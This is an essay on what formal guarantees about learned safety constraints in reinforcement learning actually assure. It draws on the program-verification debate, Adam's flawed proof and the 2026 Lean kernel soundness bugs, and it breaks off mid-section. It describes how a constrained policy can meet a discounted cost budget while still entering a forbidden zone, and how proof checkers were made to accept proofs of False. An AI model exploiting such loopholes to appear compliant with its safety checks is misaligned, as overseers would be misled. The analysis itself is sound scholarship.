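# How much assurance formal guarantees about learned safety constraints provide

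## What a formal guarantee about a safety constraint says

Safe reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that studies how programs can learn by trial and error while keeping some measure of harm within a limit. Researchers typically prove that, with enough experience, an algorithm arrives at a way of acting that is close to the best available and respects the limit. The designers may define what counts as harm themselves, or have the program infer it from data, such as recordings of how people behave.

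A formal guarantee is a proved statement of the form "if these assumptions hold, the system has this property", often with a stated tolerance and probability of error. The people who run the system need to know how confident they can be that it is safe. The guarantee helps them judge this only in combination with other facts about the program, the machine and the environment where the system operates. This is true even of ordinary software that involves no learning.

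### A correct proof and a failing program

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain the item, and repeats the step on what remains. Jon Bentley proved a version correct in his 1986 textbook *Programming Pearls*, and then tested it. Two decades later Joshua Bloch, an engineer at Google, learned that the program had a bug, and that the version he had written for Java's standard library had the same one. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, traced the fault to the line that computes the middle position:

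`int mid = (low + high) / 2;`

Bentley describes this step as taking the average of the two ends and rounding down. That is correct for mathematical integers, but a Java `int` can't exceed 2³¹ − 1 (about 2.1 billion), and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. If an array has 1.6 billion elements and the item is somewhere in the upper half, the first midpoint is about 800 million, so the second step adds 800 million to 1.6 billion. The machine stores the result as roughly −1.9 billion, halves it, and looks for an element at position −947 million. Java then stops with an error, while a C program reads outside the array, with unpredictable results. The bug occurs only in arrays of about a billion elements or more, which nobody had in the 1980s. The Java version ran for about nine years before it broke a user's program.

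Every step of Bentley's reasoning is valid, but it relies on the premise that adding `low` and `high` on the machine gives their mathematical sum, which is not always true. This is a modelling assumption, meaning a theorem's premise about the environment, the data, the function being learned or the machine. Bertrand Meyer points out in Communications of the ACM that both ends and the midpoint fit in the machine's range, and only the intermediate sum does not. He also notes that, after the proof, Bentley wondered in print how one would show that the program was free of runtime errors, and included "word overflow" among his examples.

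The usual fix is `low + (high - low) / 2`, which is mathematically equal but stays in range. In 2008 an engineer at Nokia showed Bloch that his fix for C relied on behaviour that the language standard leaves undefined. Academia Sinica's *a survey of binary search* recounts a debate among programmers over whether the fault lies in the algorithm or in the integer type, though the user's program crashes either way. Bloch concluded that it is "not sufficient merely to prove a program correct". Computer scientists have argued since 1979 about the related question of whether anyone can prove programs correct at all.

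A proof shows that a system meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must do. The specification for binary search is to take a sorted array and a key and return a position that holds the key, or report that there is none. That specification was correct. The trusted base is everything that must work for a proof to apply but that the proof does not cover, such as the compiler, the runtime and the processor. Bentley's proof left the machine's arithmetic in the trusted base, and for large arrays that arithmetic did not behave as the proof required.

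### Reward, cost and the budget

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The surroundings then move to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to collect more reward. Later rewards count for less because the reward at step t is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

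For safety, designers add a second number, the cost, which is high when something bad happens. They then ask for as much reward as possible while the expected total cost stays under a budget d. This is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which the field takes from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent follows π, and J_C(π) is the same sum for costs:

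J_R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) used this model for an early method of training neural networks under constraints, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from it. The common way to solve it is to penalise cost with a weight λ. The agent maximises J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), and the algorithm raises λ when J_C(π) is above d and lowers it when J_C(π) is below d.

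J_C is an average, which limits what the constraint rules out. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a chemical process that has to stay below a maximum temperature. A CMDP keeps the expected cost of overheating, over many runs, below the threshold, but it does not forbid the process to overheat on a given occasion.

A designer who wants no violations at all can set the budget to zero, as in *SB-TRPO* (2025). Because costs in that paper are never negative, their average can be zero only if the probability of incurring any cost is zero. Most earlier work allows a positive budget. Papers also differ on when the constraint applies. *SB-TRPO* applies it only to the finished policy, on the assumption that training takes place in simulation, where violations do no harm. Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during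 training to nearly satisfy it.

### A delivery robot

The following example will serve throughout. A robot carries parcels across a site that has a forbidden zone, say a loading bay where lorries reverse. Each step in the zone costs 1 and every other step costs 0. The discount factor is 0.99. A robot that never left the zone would run up

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

so no policy, however bad, can have a total discounted cost above 100.

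A budget of 1 is less strict than it looks. A robot that starts one trip in ten with ten steps through the loading bay, and otherwise stays out, has an expected cost of about 0.96 and satisfies the constraint. Because of discounting, a robot can also satisfy it by staying out of the bay for 500 steps, a little over eight minutes at one step per second, and then entering and staying there permanently. Its total discounted cost is about 0.66. A theorem about the CMDP would hold for both robots.

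People drove the robot around the site by remote control, and a program inferred the forbidden zone from where they did and did not go. The zone is therefore a learned constraint, a rule about what is unsafe that a program infers from demonstrations, labels or other data, rather than one a designer writes down. This leaves two cost functions to distinguish. The true cost c is 1 wherever the robot should not be. The learned cost ĉ, which the robot trains against, is 1 wherever the program inferred that the robot should not be.

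*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses the same notation for costs that a program learns from people's judgements of recorded runs. It proves that its algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy for the problem defined by the learned cost ĉ. How far ĉ can differ from the true cost c has to be tested by experiment. In one simulated navigation task, the limit on true cost was 20. An algorithm with access to the true cost ended at 20.7 on average, while a rival method that had to learn the cost ended at about 27, a third over the limit. The rival method's cost had levelled off, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the policy was satisfying the constraint it had learned.

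### The form of a guarantee and its links to the robot

Most guarantees in this field share one form:

If the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm returns a policy π such that

J_R(π) ≥ (the reward of the best policy within budget) − ε, and

J_C(π) ≤ d + ε

The tolerance ε is how far the result may fall short, and δ is the probability that the whole conclusion fails. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, prove a theorem of this kind, though they write the constraint as a quantity to keep high and not as a cost to keep low. They assume finitely many states and actions, reward and cost functions that the algorithm has from the start, and a simulator that will produce a sample next state for any state and action. The number of samples the algorithm needs then grows, apart from logarithmic factors,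 as

S × A × log(1/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Halving the tolerance therefore takes four times the data, while a smaller δ is cheap. They call this version relaxed feasibility, because the policy may overspend by ε. For strict feasibility the second line becomes J_C(π) ≤ d, with no allowance. That takes more samples, and the number rises steeply when even the safest policy comes close to using up the budget.

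Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove both the relaxed and the strict version without a simulator, for an agent that learns from its own experience in episodes of fixed length. They too assume a known cost function, and remark that the result extends easily to an unknown one. That extension would presumably suit an agent that can observe the true cost as it acts, which the delivery robot cannot do because it has only ĉ.

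The probability δ describes the luck of the training data. With δ = 0.05, in up to one training run in twenty the samples may be so unrepresentative that the conclusion fails, and the theorem then puts no limit on how badly the policy behaves. This does not mean that the robot enters the loading bay on at most 5% of its trips. A limit on how often the robot misbehaves is a separate quantity, and *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) provides both. It caps the probability that a run of the policy breaks its cost limit, and its learner returns a policy that respects the cap with a further, separately stated probability. For the robot, the guarantee might be that the cost exceeds the limit on at most one trip in a thousand, and that the training procedure produces such a policy at least 95% of the time.

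Six links connect a theorem of this form to the robot on the site, and any one can fail while the others hold.

- The proof. Its writer may have made a mistake, so that the conclusion does not follow from the assumptions.
- The checker. If a program checked the proof, a fault in that program may have let it accept a proof of a false statement.
- The code. The team may be running something other than the algorithm in the theorem. The policy in Liu and colleagues' theorem, for instance, is a mixture of all the policies from training, and a team that installs only the last of them has a robot the theorem does not cover.
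- The specification. The inferred zone may leave out part of the loading bay, and a robot that respects ĉ perfectly will then drive through it. The difference between what the specification says and what people need the system to do is the specification gap.
- The size of the bound. A true bound may be too weak to matter: a proof that the robot's cost stays below 150 is worthless when no policy can exceed 100. Such a bound is vacuous. The danger is real, since in the bound that Achiam and colleagues prove for a single update of their algorithm, the possible overspend carries a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which for the robot is 10,000.
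- The assumptions. The site may not behave as the theorem requires, for example because building work has changed the routes since training. Binary search failed at this link.

### Assurance

The site's operator wants what engineers call assurance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *System Assurance* defines it as "justified confidence that the system functions as intended", and adds that the system should be free of exploitable vulnerabilities. One definition in NIST's *security assurance* differs slightly, using the word for the grounds for that confidence. Here, assurance means justified confidence, and the grounds are whatever justifies it.

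A proof connects a conclusion to premises, and its validity does not depend on where it is applied. Assurance concerns a particular system in a particular setting. It comes in degrees, and it can fall when the setting changes even if the system does not. Bentley's proof is as valid now as it was in 1986, but it gives no assurance that his program will work on two billion elements. Assurance also does not require certainty. After repairing the program, Bloch wrote that he strongly suspected it was now free of bugs but did not know.

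Standards bodies treat proof as one part of assurance. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the final draft of an international standard on the vocabulary of assurance, centers on claims about a system, supported by argument and evidence. *Building Confidence* (Haugen, 2025), from the Norwegian certification company DNV, treats verification as one way to produce such evidence. Suppose the operator claims that the robot does not endanger anyone in the loading bay. The theorem is evidence for one step of the argument, that the policy keeps its average learned cost within budget. Another step is to show that the learned zone covers the bay, which requires someone to walk the site with a map.

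## The argument over program proofs since 1979

In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) traced program proofs to Alan Turing and John von Neumann in the 1940s and credited Robert Floyd with the general method in 1967. In this method, the person writing the proof attaches statements to certain points in the program, such as "the first k items are now in order", and shows that whenever one statement holds, the next will hold when the machine reaches it. By the late 1970s, the designers of the programming language Euclid expected people to verify every program written in it.

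### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that program verification would fail. Their argument began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Someone with a new proof explains it to colleagues and, if they find it interesting, writes it up. Referees read it, then a wider audience does, and if the result matters, people restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs. This process exposes mistakes, though sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. De Millo and colleagues concluded that a proof by itself does little to raise confidence, which comes from other people reading, restating and using it.

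They argued that a program proof gets none of this attention, so people can only take it on faith. The proof of even a small program can fill dozens of pages with dull, routine substitutions, and "Nobody is ever going to read it". Nobody will borrow from it either, since a proof about one program has no necessary bearing on another.

One answer is to have a computer read the proofs. De Millo and colleagues doubted that anyone could build a fully automatic verifier, but imagined one for the sake of argument. In their example, a programmer feeds in a 300-line program and comes back hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". He now knows that the program matches its specification, but not within what limits it works or what it does outside them. They thought the message would never appear in practice, because every large program has faults.

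De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also doubted that anyone could write adequate specifications. A specification for the greatest common divisor of two numbers is short and has not changed in centuries, but one for the French national railway's payroll had to cover more than 3,000 pay rates. Specifications for real systems are often about as large as the systems themselves, and they change daily. People's requirements for a program also start out informal, and no proof covers the step of turning them into a formal specification. Programmers then revise the specification when the program fails, so the two are no longer independent checks on each other.

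Finally, De Millo and colleagues worried about how people would behave once they had a proof. The designers of the programming language Euclid had made no special provision for run-time errors, because verified programs should not have any. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect: the more firmly designers believe a system cannot fail, the worse the failure is when it comes.

### The first replies

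Edsger Dijkstra had already answered a 1977 conference version of the paper in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. He wrote that proofs had raised people's confidence in particular programs, and that researchers in the field did show each other their work. He called the picture of monstrous proofs, with about 66 lines of proof for each line of program, a caricature, and said that part of a mathematician's job is to find theorems that have short proofs.

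The journal printed letters in response, *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), most of them from delighted readers. Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, could not recall a case where a correctness proof would have helped. In his experience, the expensive errors were in specifications. Leslie Lamport disagreed, writing that a program is a mathematical object and that one supported only by a few successful tests is a conjecture. In a later note on this *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport explained that he had meant it as a plea to the journal's publisher, which was printing algorithms without asking for any argument that they worked. He thought that De Millo and colleagues had made some excellent observations, but had compared sensible engineers with only the most naive advocates of proof.

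W. D. Maurer, of George Washington University, wrote the most detailed reply. He pointed out that people trust compilers even though nobody reads the machine code they produce. He also conceded part of the point about specifications. Showing that a program is correct takes a formal step, from the program to its specification, and an informal step, from the specification to what the users want. A verified program might still send a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had specified that it should not.

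Maurer denied that proofs are too dull to discuss, and gave an example. A colleague could not show that an 11-line sorting program always stops. The program moves along a list of 100 numbers with an index I. If two neighbours are in order it steps forward. If they are not, it swaps them and steps back to check again, except at the start of the list, where it steps forward. Because I moves both ways, its progress towards 100 proves nothing. Maurer was driving home when he thought of counting U, the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order. The useful quantity turned out to be

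2U − I + 99

A step forward without a swap raises I by 1, so the quantity falls by 1. A swap lowers U by 1, which lowers the quantity by 2, and the step back raises it by 1, for a net fall of 1. A swap at the start of the list lowers the quantity by 3. Because the quantity is a whole number that falls at every step and cannot go below zero while the program is running, the program must stop. Maurer turned the car round to tell his colleague.

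De Millo and colleagues replied that this supported their own argument. They said Maurer had thought about the sorting program because it was short and interesting, and that nobody would do the same for a report-writing routine deep inside an accounting package. They added that there was no objective evidence that proofs were as effective as ordinary testing.

### Abstract programs and physical machines

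The philosopher James Fetzer had a different objection, which would apply even to a short proof that everyone had read. In *Program Verification* (1988), he argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and people learn what physical processes do from experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that no method could guarantee a program's performance with complete reliability, even in theory. In binary search, for example, anyone can prove that the average of two integers lies between them, but people have to observe a chip to learn what it does when it adds two numbers.

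Ten researchers (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989) protested in *Editorial Process Verification* that Fetzer's article was "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous", and said that nobody in the field claimed an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer narrowed the dispute in his printed reply. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive. He denied having called verification useless; he was criticizing the belief that it can guarantee performance, which he found in the writings of Dijkstra and of Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field.

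Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, argues that the claim that program verification is impossible can be refuted in a few lines. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is a statement that is always true, the proof takes one step, even for a program on real hardware. This refutes the claim as Ladkin states it, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to rely on a program, because every possible behaviour satisfies such a specification.

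The logician Jon Barwise gave a more useful answer in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), which treated program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, where every result is conditional. A theorem about a mathematical model applies to the physical thing if the model fits it. Usually nobody can prove that the model fits, so the evidence comes from testing its predictions. Barwise used the term "Fallacy of Identification" for confusing a model with the thing it models, and he thought Fetzer's opponents sometimes committed it. But he saw no reason to single out computers. People build them and know how they work, so models of them are better than most.

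Barwise had illustrated the opposing view with Hoare's 1969 statement that reasoning from a program's text can reveal everything the program will do. The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point out that Barwise had left out Hoare's words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that this did not settle the matter, because "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

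He was more worried about whether the algorithm suits the job. A proof that a program carries out an algorithm is of little use if the job needs a different algorithm. To show that a whole computer system does what people want, one also needs a model of its surroundings, including the beliefs and habits of its users. He wrote that modelling the computer is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling those surroundings.

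Barwise took this concern from Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The station's radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. The officers did not retaliate, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. A proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the alarm, because the designers had not accounted for the moon.

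Smith explained that a computer acts on a model of the world, and that every model leaves most things out. For example, some traffic lights detect vehicles by their metal, so they often miss bicycles. Program proofs rest on logicians' precise theory of how a program or description relates to a model, but Smith wrote that there was no theory of how the model relates to the world. Because the computer still acts in the world, a specification gap can cause harm even when the proof is perfect.

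### The VIPER microprocessor

VIPER was a chip that the British Ministry of Defence's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment designed for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power plants. *The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) describes it as the first microprocessor on the market to come with a claim that its design had been proved correct. Avra Cohn, at the University of Cambridge, did much of the proof work and explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) how much of the design it covered. The designers had described the chip at several levels of detail, and the plan was to prove that each level agreed with the one above.

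| Description of VIPER | What it covers | State of Cohn's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level specification | The effect of each instruction on the memory and visible registers | The standard for the levels below |
| Major state model | Each instruction as a sequence of events | Proved to agree with the top level |
| Block model | Units such as the instruction decoder, arithmetic unit and memory, and the connections between them | Behaviour worked out, but agreement with the top level not proved |
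| Circuit of logic gates | The detailed design | Outside the project |

The completed proof was weaker than it sounds. Both upper levels used the same symbol for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not show that the chip adds correctly. The top-level specification also left out what happens when an operator resets the chip or the memory fails to respond, so no proof against it could cover either case.

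Cohn found errors in both upper-level models, although the chips themselves did not seem to have them. The manufacturers were already building chips when she started on the major state model, and they apparently worked from different documents. Cohn also mistakenly swapped the names of two lines when she turned a diagram of the block model into logic, and then derived plausible results from the faulty description. She noticed the error only later, while looking through the description unsystematically. She concluded that a proof relates two models, and that nobody can prove anything about the chip itself or about what its designers had in mind.

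Sellers were meanwhile advertising VIPER chips as verified. Charter Technologies, a company that sold VIPER development tools, sued the Ministry of Defence over the claims of proof, but went into liquidation before a court could hear the case. Cohn praised the designers for planning a proof from the start. She objected to the use of the word "verified" without qualification. The formal theorem lists its assumptions, but writers of advertisements and summaries can easily leave them out.

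### The predictions and the record

The prediction that nobody would produce or check long formal proofs was wrong. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, cited machine-checked proofs of optimising compilers, parts of operating systems and the four-colour theorem, for which Kempe had published a faulty proof. They also explained that the 1979 estimates of proof length were so discouraging because De Millo and colleagues had imagined proofs that go all the way back to the axioms. A checker can instead build on earlier theorems, as mathematicians do.

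AI has since taken over most of the labour. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, from February 2026, translates all 1,276 statements in a textbook on logic and programming from one proof language, Rocq, into another, Lean, with a machine-checked proof that each translation is equivalent to the original. AI models completed 97% of them without help. The other 39 were held up by six very hard ones. A person spent about 15 hours on those six, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that people alone would have needed about 2.75 person-years, assuming the typical pace of earlier verification projects, about 2,600 lines per person-year.

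The proofs come to about 215,000 lines for 6,000 lines of original text, or 36 to one, about half the ratio that Dijkstra called a caricature. De Millo and colleagues were not far wrong about the length of such proofs, and they were right that nobody would want to read them. A program now checks every line, so this has largely stopped mattering, which they did not expect. But people have to trust the checker, which can have bugs of its own.

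They also saw no reason to believe that a large verification could be the sum of many small ones. In the textbook, more than 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, and models never succeeded when they tried to handle more than nine of these dependencies at once. The project worked because the models received the earlier statements already translated and proved and added only one new piece at a time, while the proof checker confirmed that the pieces fitted together. Maurer had described the same approach for subroutines in 1979.

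The argument about specifications has held up much better. Theorem Labs chose a task in which the original text determines what each translation has to mean, so people needed to define "equivalent" only once. That definition still took care, because under the simplest one all true statements are equivalent. "True" would count as a translation of "my C++ compiler is correct", and a checker would accept a proof of their equivalence. The team had to require that the parts of each statement correspond as well.

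No such original exists for the delivery robot. Even if AI made the robot's theorem effortless to prove, somebody would still have to find out where the loading bay is. Forty years later, Lipton (2019) was still asking in *a polemical overreach*, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, has come to a similar view. In a column that egdaylight quotes on a blog, she writes that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

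There is less evidence about the Titanic effect, but one prominent team has avoided the complacency behind it. For *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), Paulson asked Gerwin Klein how his colleagues test seL4, an operating system kernel with a proof covering all its functions. They still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it doesn't cover, the kernel's speed, and whether the kernel's interface is what they intended. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether. Researchers have also looked for bugs in verified compilers and kernels, which provides the kind of evidence De Millo and colleagues found missing in 1979.

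### Fetzer's distinction and the delivery robot

A convergence theorem in safe reinforcement learning is about a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), an abstract object, so its proof can be conclusive. The robot is a physical machine in a yard that is sometimes wet, so any verification of it is, in Fetzer's terms, relative.

Engineers build chips to behave like their models, so Barwise could answer that the gap between model and machine is small for ordinary software. That answer is fair for the robot's processor. But a CMDP also models the robot's surroundings, which Barwise thought much harder, and nobody built the yard to match a table of probabilities. Like the proof of binary search, a proof about the robot depends on the machine's arithmetic, but it also depends on how lorries, drivers and wet concrete behave.

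Barwise also suggested that if the world is continuous enough, assumptions that are nearly true will lead to conclusions that are nearly true. De Millo and colleagues thought that programs are not like that, since changing one line can wreck a system. The expected cost in a CMDP does vary continuously with the probabilities, but it can vary steeply. Suppose that in the model the robot's policy never enters the loading bay, so its expected cost is 0. In the real yard, each step carries a chance of one in a thousand that the robot slides into the bay and gets stuck there. Being stuck costs 100 in total, so the true expected cost V satisfies

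V = 0.99 × (0.999 × V + 0.001 × 100)

which gives V ≈ 9, nine times the budget of 1. The model's probabilities were off by only a tenth of a percentage point at each step, and the theorem about the model is still true. The operator could discover the problem only by running the robot in the yard, where a few thousand steps would probably be enough.

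## Errors in proofs and in the programs that check them

If the proof of the delivery robot's theorem contains a mistake, the theorem may be false. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually write their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and rely on other researchers to read and check them, a social process that De Millo and colleagues described in 1979. A false theorem can circulate for years before a reader finds the mistake.

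### The convergence proof for Adam

Adam is one of the most widely used algorithms for adjusting the weights of a neural network during training. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published it in 2014 with a convergence theorem for a simple setting. At each step t, the algorithm picks a number x_t and then incurs a loss f_t(x_t), where f_t is a convex function, such as one whose graph is a straight line or a bowl. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice of x. According to the theorem, the average regret per step shrinks to zero.

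In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2018), Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar identified a mistake in the proof and gave a counterexample to the theorem. Adam divides each slope g_t by the square root of v_t, a running average of recent squared slopes:

v_t = βv_{t−1} + (1 − β)g_t²

x_{t+1} = x_t − α_t g_t / √v_t

Here β sets how quickly the average forgets, and the step size α_t shrinks over time. (Adam normally averages the slopes too, but the example switches this off.) Suppose that x must lie between −1 and 1, that β is 0.1, and that the losses repeat in rounds of three: 3x, −x, −x. Each round adds up to x, so the best choice is x = −1. After a few rounds, v_t settles into a cycle:

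| Loss | Slope | v_t | Change in x, as a multiple of α_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3 | 8.21 | −1.05 |
| −x | −1 | 1.72 | +0.76 |
| −x | −1 | 1.07 | +0.97 |

Each full round raises x by about 0.68 times the step size, so x climbs to +1, the worst possible choice, and the average regret approaches 2/3. The large slope should push x down, but it immediately increases v_t, which reduces the slope's effect.

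The mistake in the proof is small. The proof adds up terms of the form

(√v_t / α_t − √v_{t−1} / α_{t−1}) × (x_t − x\*)²

where x\* is the best fixed choice, and replaces each squared distance with the largest value it could have. That gives an upper limit only if the first bracket is never negative. In some earlier algorithms v_t can only grow, so the bracket is never negative, but in the example v_t falls from 8.21 to 1.72. Reddi, Kale and Kumar repaired the algorithm by dividing by the largest v_t so far. In the example x then moves down by about 0.35 times the step size each round, as it should.

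Most people kept using the original Adam because it trains networks well. That success had not exposed the error in the theorem, which covered every sequence of convex losses, including ones that don't occur in ordinary training. Good test results for the robot would not reveal this kind of error either.

Refereed proofs in reinforcement learning theory have also contained errors. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) lists a 2012 paper on a method called off-policy actor-critic. According to its erratum, a major result in the refereed version was entirely wrong. A 2021 paper reports that an earlier refereed proof of its own main result was not really a proof. The second edition of a standard textbook repairs a major gap in the first. According to Zhang, experts know of other gaps that nobody has written down.

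### How much of the theory a computer has checked

Zhang's remedy was to write the proofs in Lean, so that a computer could check every step. Earlier projects had mostly covered planning, where the algorithm knows the transition probabilities and does not have to learn from samples. CertRL (Vajjha and colleagues, 2021), for example, proved in Rocq, then called Coq, that two classic planning methods converge. Zhang proved the convergence of Q-learning, which keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the long-run reward for taking action a in state s. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, it makes the update

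q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α_t [r + γ max_b q(s′, b) − q(s, a)]

According to the theorem, these estimates converge with probability 1 to the correct values for the best policy. It assumes finitely many states and actions, a fixed policy for choosing actions during learning, and a step size of 1/(t + 2)^ν with ν between 2/3 and 1. The agent must also be able to get from any state and action to any other, and its returns to a given state and action must not be limited to multiples of some fixed number of steps greater than 1.

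A learner that meets these conditions would be unsuitable for the delivery site, because if the loading bay is one of the states, the robot has to keep driving into it for as long as it learns. The theorem also gives no convergence rate, so the operator can't use it to work out how close the estimates are after a million steps. Zhang expects convergence rates to be straightforward to add, but thinks that covering algorithms whose policy changes as they learn would require major changes to the framework.

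None of the earlier formalisations that Zhang lists covers a CMDP. The closest covers optimality conditions for smooth constrained optimisation, which involves no agent or random outcomes. The robot's theorem has therefore probably been proved only on paper.

The amount of work required explains part of this. Zhang started with no knowledge of Lean, and the project took three months of part-time work and roughly 10,000 lines. About 1,000 of those lines prove one formula, for an average over a Markov chain's future states, that a human reader would accept at a glance. In November 2025 Zhang judged that language models could not do the job alone, but they have improved a great deal since then. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, and DeMillo and Lipton report in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) that 162 of them came with proofs checked in Lean. The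 main obstacle to a machine-checked theorem about CMDPs is now probably a lack of interest in producing one.

People still have to check what the theorem says. *AI4SLT* (2026) used AI agents to formalise statistical learning theory in Lean, and three false statements survived several rounds of the AI's own review. One of them bounded the area under a curve by a rectangle, which fails if the curve rises and falls. The agent never found complete proofs of these statements and kept proposing bigger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. Lean rejected the attempted proofs, which was a useful warning that something was wrong with the statements.

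### How a small kernel reduces what people must trust

In Lean, a statement is a type, just as "integer" is a type in other programming languages, and a proof is an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "if the cost is at most 1, it is at most 100" is a function that turns any proof of the first claim into a proof of the second. A small program called the kernel works out the type of each proof and checks that it matches the statement. The kernel applies a fixed set of rules and does not search for proofs.

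The programs that find proofs are separate from the kernel and can be huge and unreliable, because the kernel rejects a faulty expression wherever it came from. If the kernel is correct, a proof it accepts is valid even if a language model found it by guessing at random. DeMillo and Lipton, who wrote the 1979 paper with Alan Perlis, overlook this when they say that a mathematician who accepts OpenAI's checked papers must trust the language model's reasoning.

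A soundness bug lets a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. People who look for these bugs look for proofs of False, which is logicians' name for a statement that has no proof. Every other statement follows from False, so a kernel that accepts a proof of it can be made to accept anything.

A kernel reduces the trusted base but doesn't remove it. The kernel runs on other software, which can also have bugs: kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error in the Lean runtime. Some proofs also rely on Lean running compiled code and accepting the result, which adds the whole compiler to the trusted base. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that faults in this process have produced proofs of False. It also describes a bug in older versions that let one proof-finding command report success when no theorem had passed the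 kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) has a screenshot of Lean's editor marking a nonsensical proof as accepted. The fault was outside the kernel, in a function for cutting up text.

Even with a perfect kernel, a certificate shows only that a statement follows in Lean's theory. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) stresses that the statement is guaranteed true only if that theory is sound. The bugs below were all mistakes in programs, not in the theory.

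### Searching for proofs of False

In the summer of 2026, people using AI models found several ways to make Lean's kernel accept a proof of False. On 22 July Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The notes from Lean (2026) play down the danger because an attacker could exploit the bug only by running a program inside the kernel's process, which already allowed cruder ways to cheat.

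The second fix came six days later. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did Nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

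Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False on 28 July and reported it. The Lean team's account, excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the double failure to two unrelated bugs. For certain complicated definitions of data types, Lean's kernel dropped part of the definition before checking it. Nanoda did check that part, but it failed to compare a name in another kind of expression. In the file, the part that Lean's kernel skipped was one that Nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's bug had been fixed a week before the report about Lean, so only a slightly old version accepted the file.

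DeMillo and Lipton blame the failure on "shared architectural blind spots". That explanation is wrong for Nanoda in this case, but it fits a third checker, lean4lean, which had the same bug and whose handling of data types is ported from the official checker. It may also fit a fault that became known in August, when Nanoda accepted the same false proof as Lean's kernel.

OpenAI's Daniel Selsam reported that fault and two others, all of which he had found with the company's internal models. Lean's August release notes describe how they worked:

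| Fault fixed in August 2026 | Effect on other checkers |
|---|---|
| The kernel's answer on whether two expressions are equal could depend on earlier questions | Nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| When the kernel could not tell whether something was a statement, it treated the answer as "no" | Nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably did not have the bug |
| A counter in the runtime could overflow and corrupt memory, on machines with at least 18 GB free | Nanoda and other checkers that do not use Lean's runtime were safe |

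### Two checkers and one search

A second checker is most useful against accidental errors. Suppose a bug in Lean's kernel lets through a mathematician's honest mistake. Nanoda, another checker, has bugs too, but there is little reason to expect one of them to let through the same mistake.

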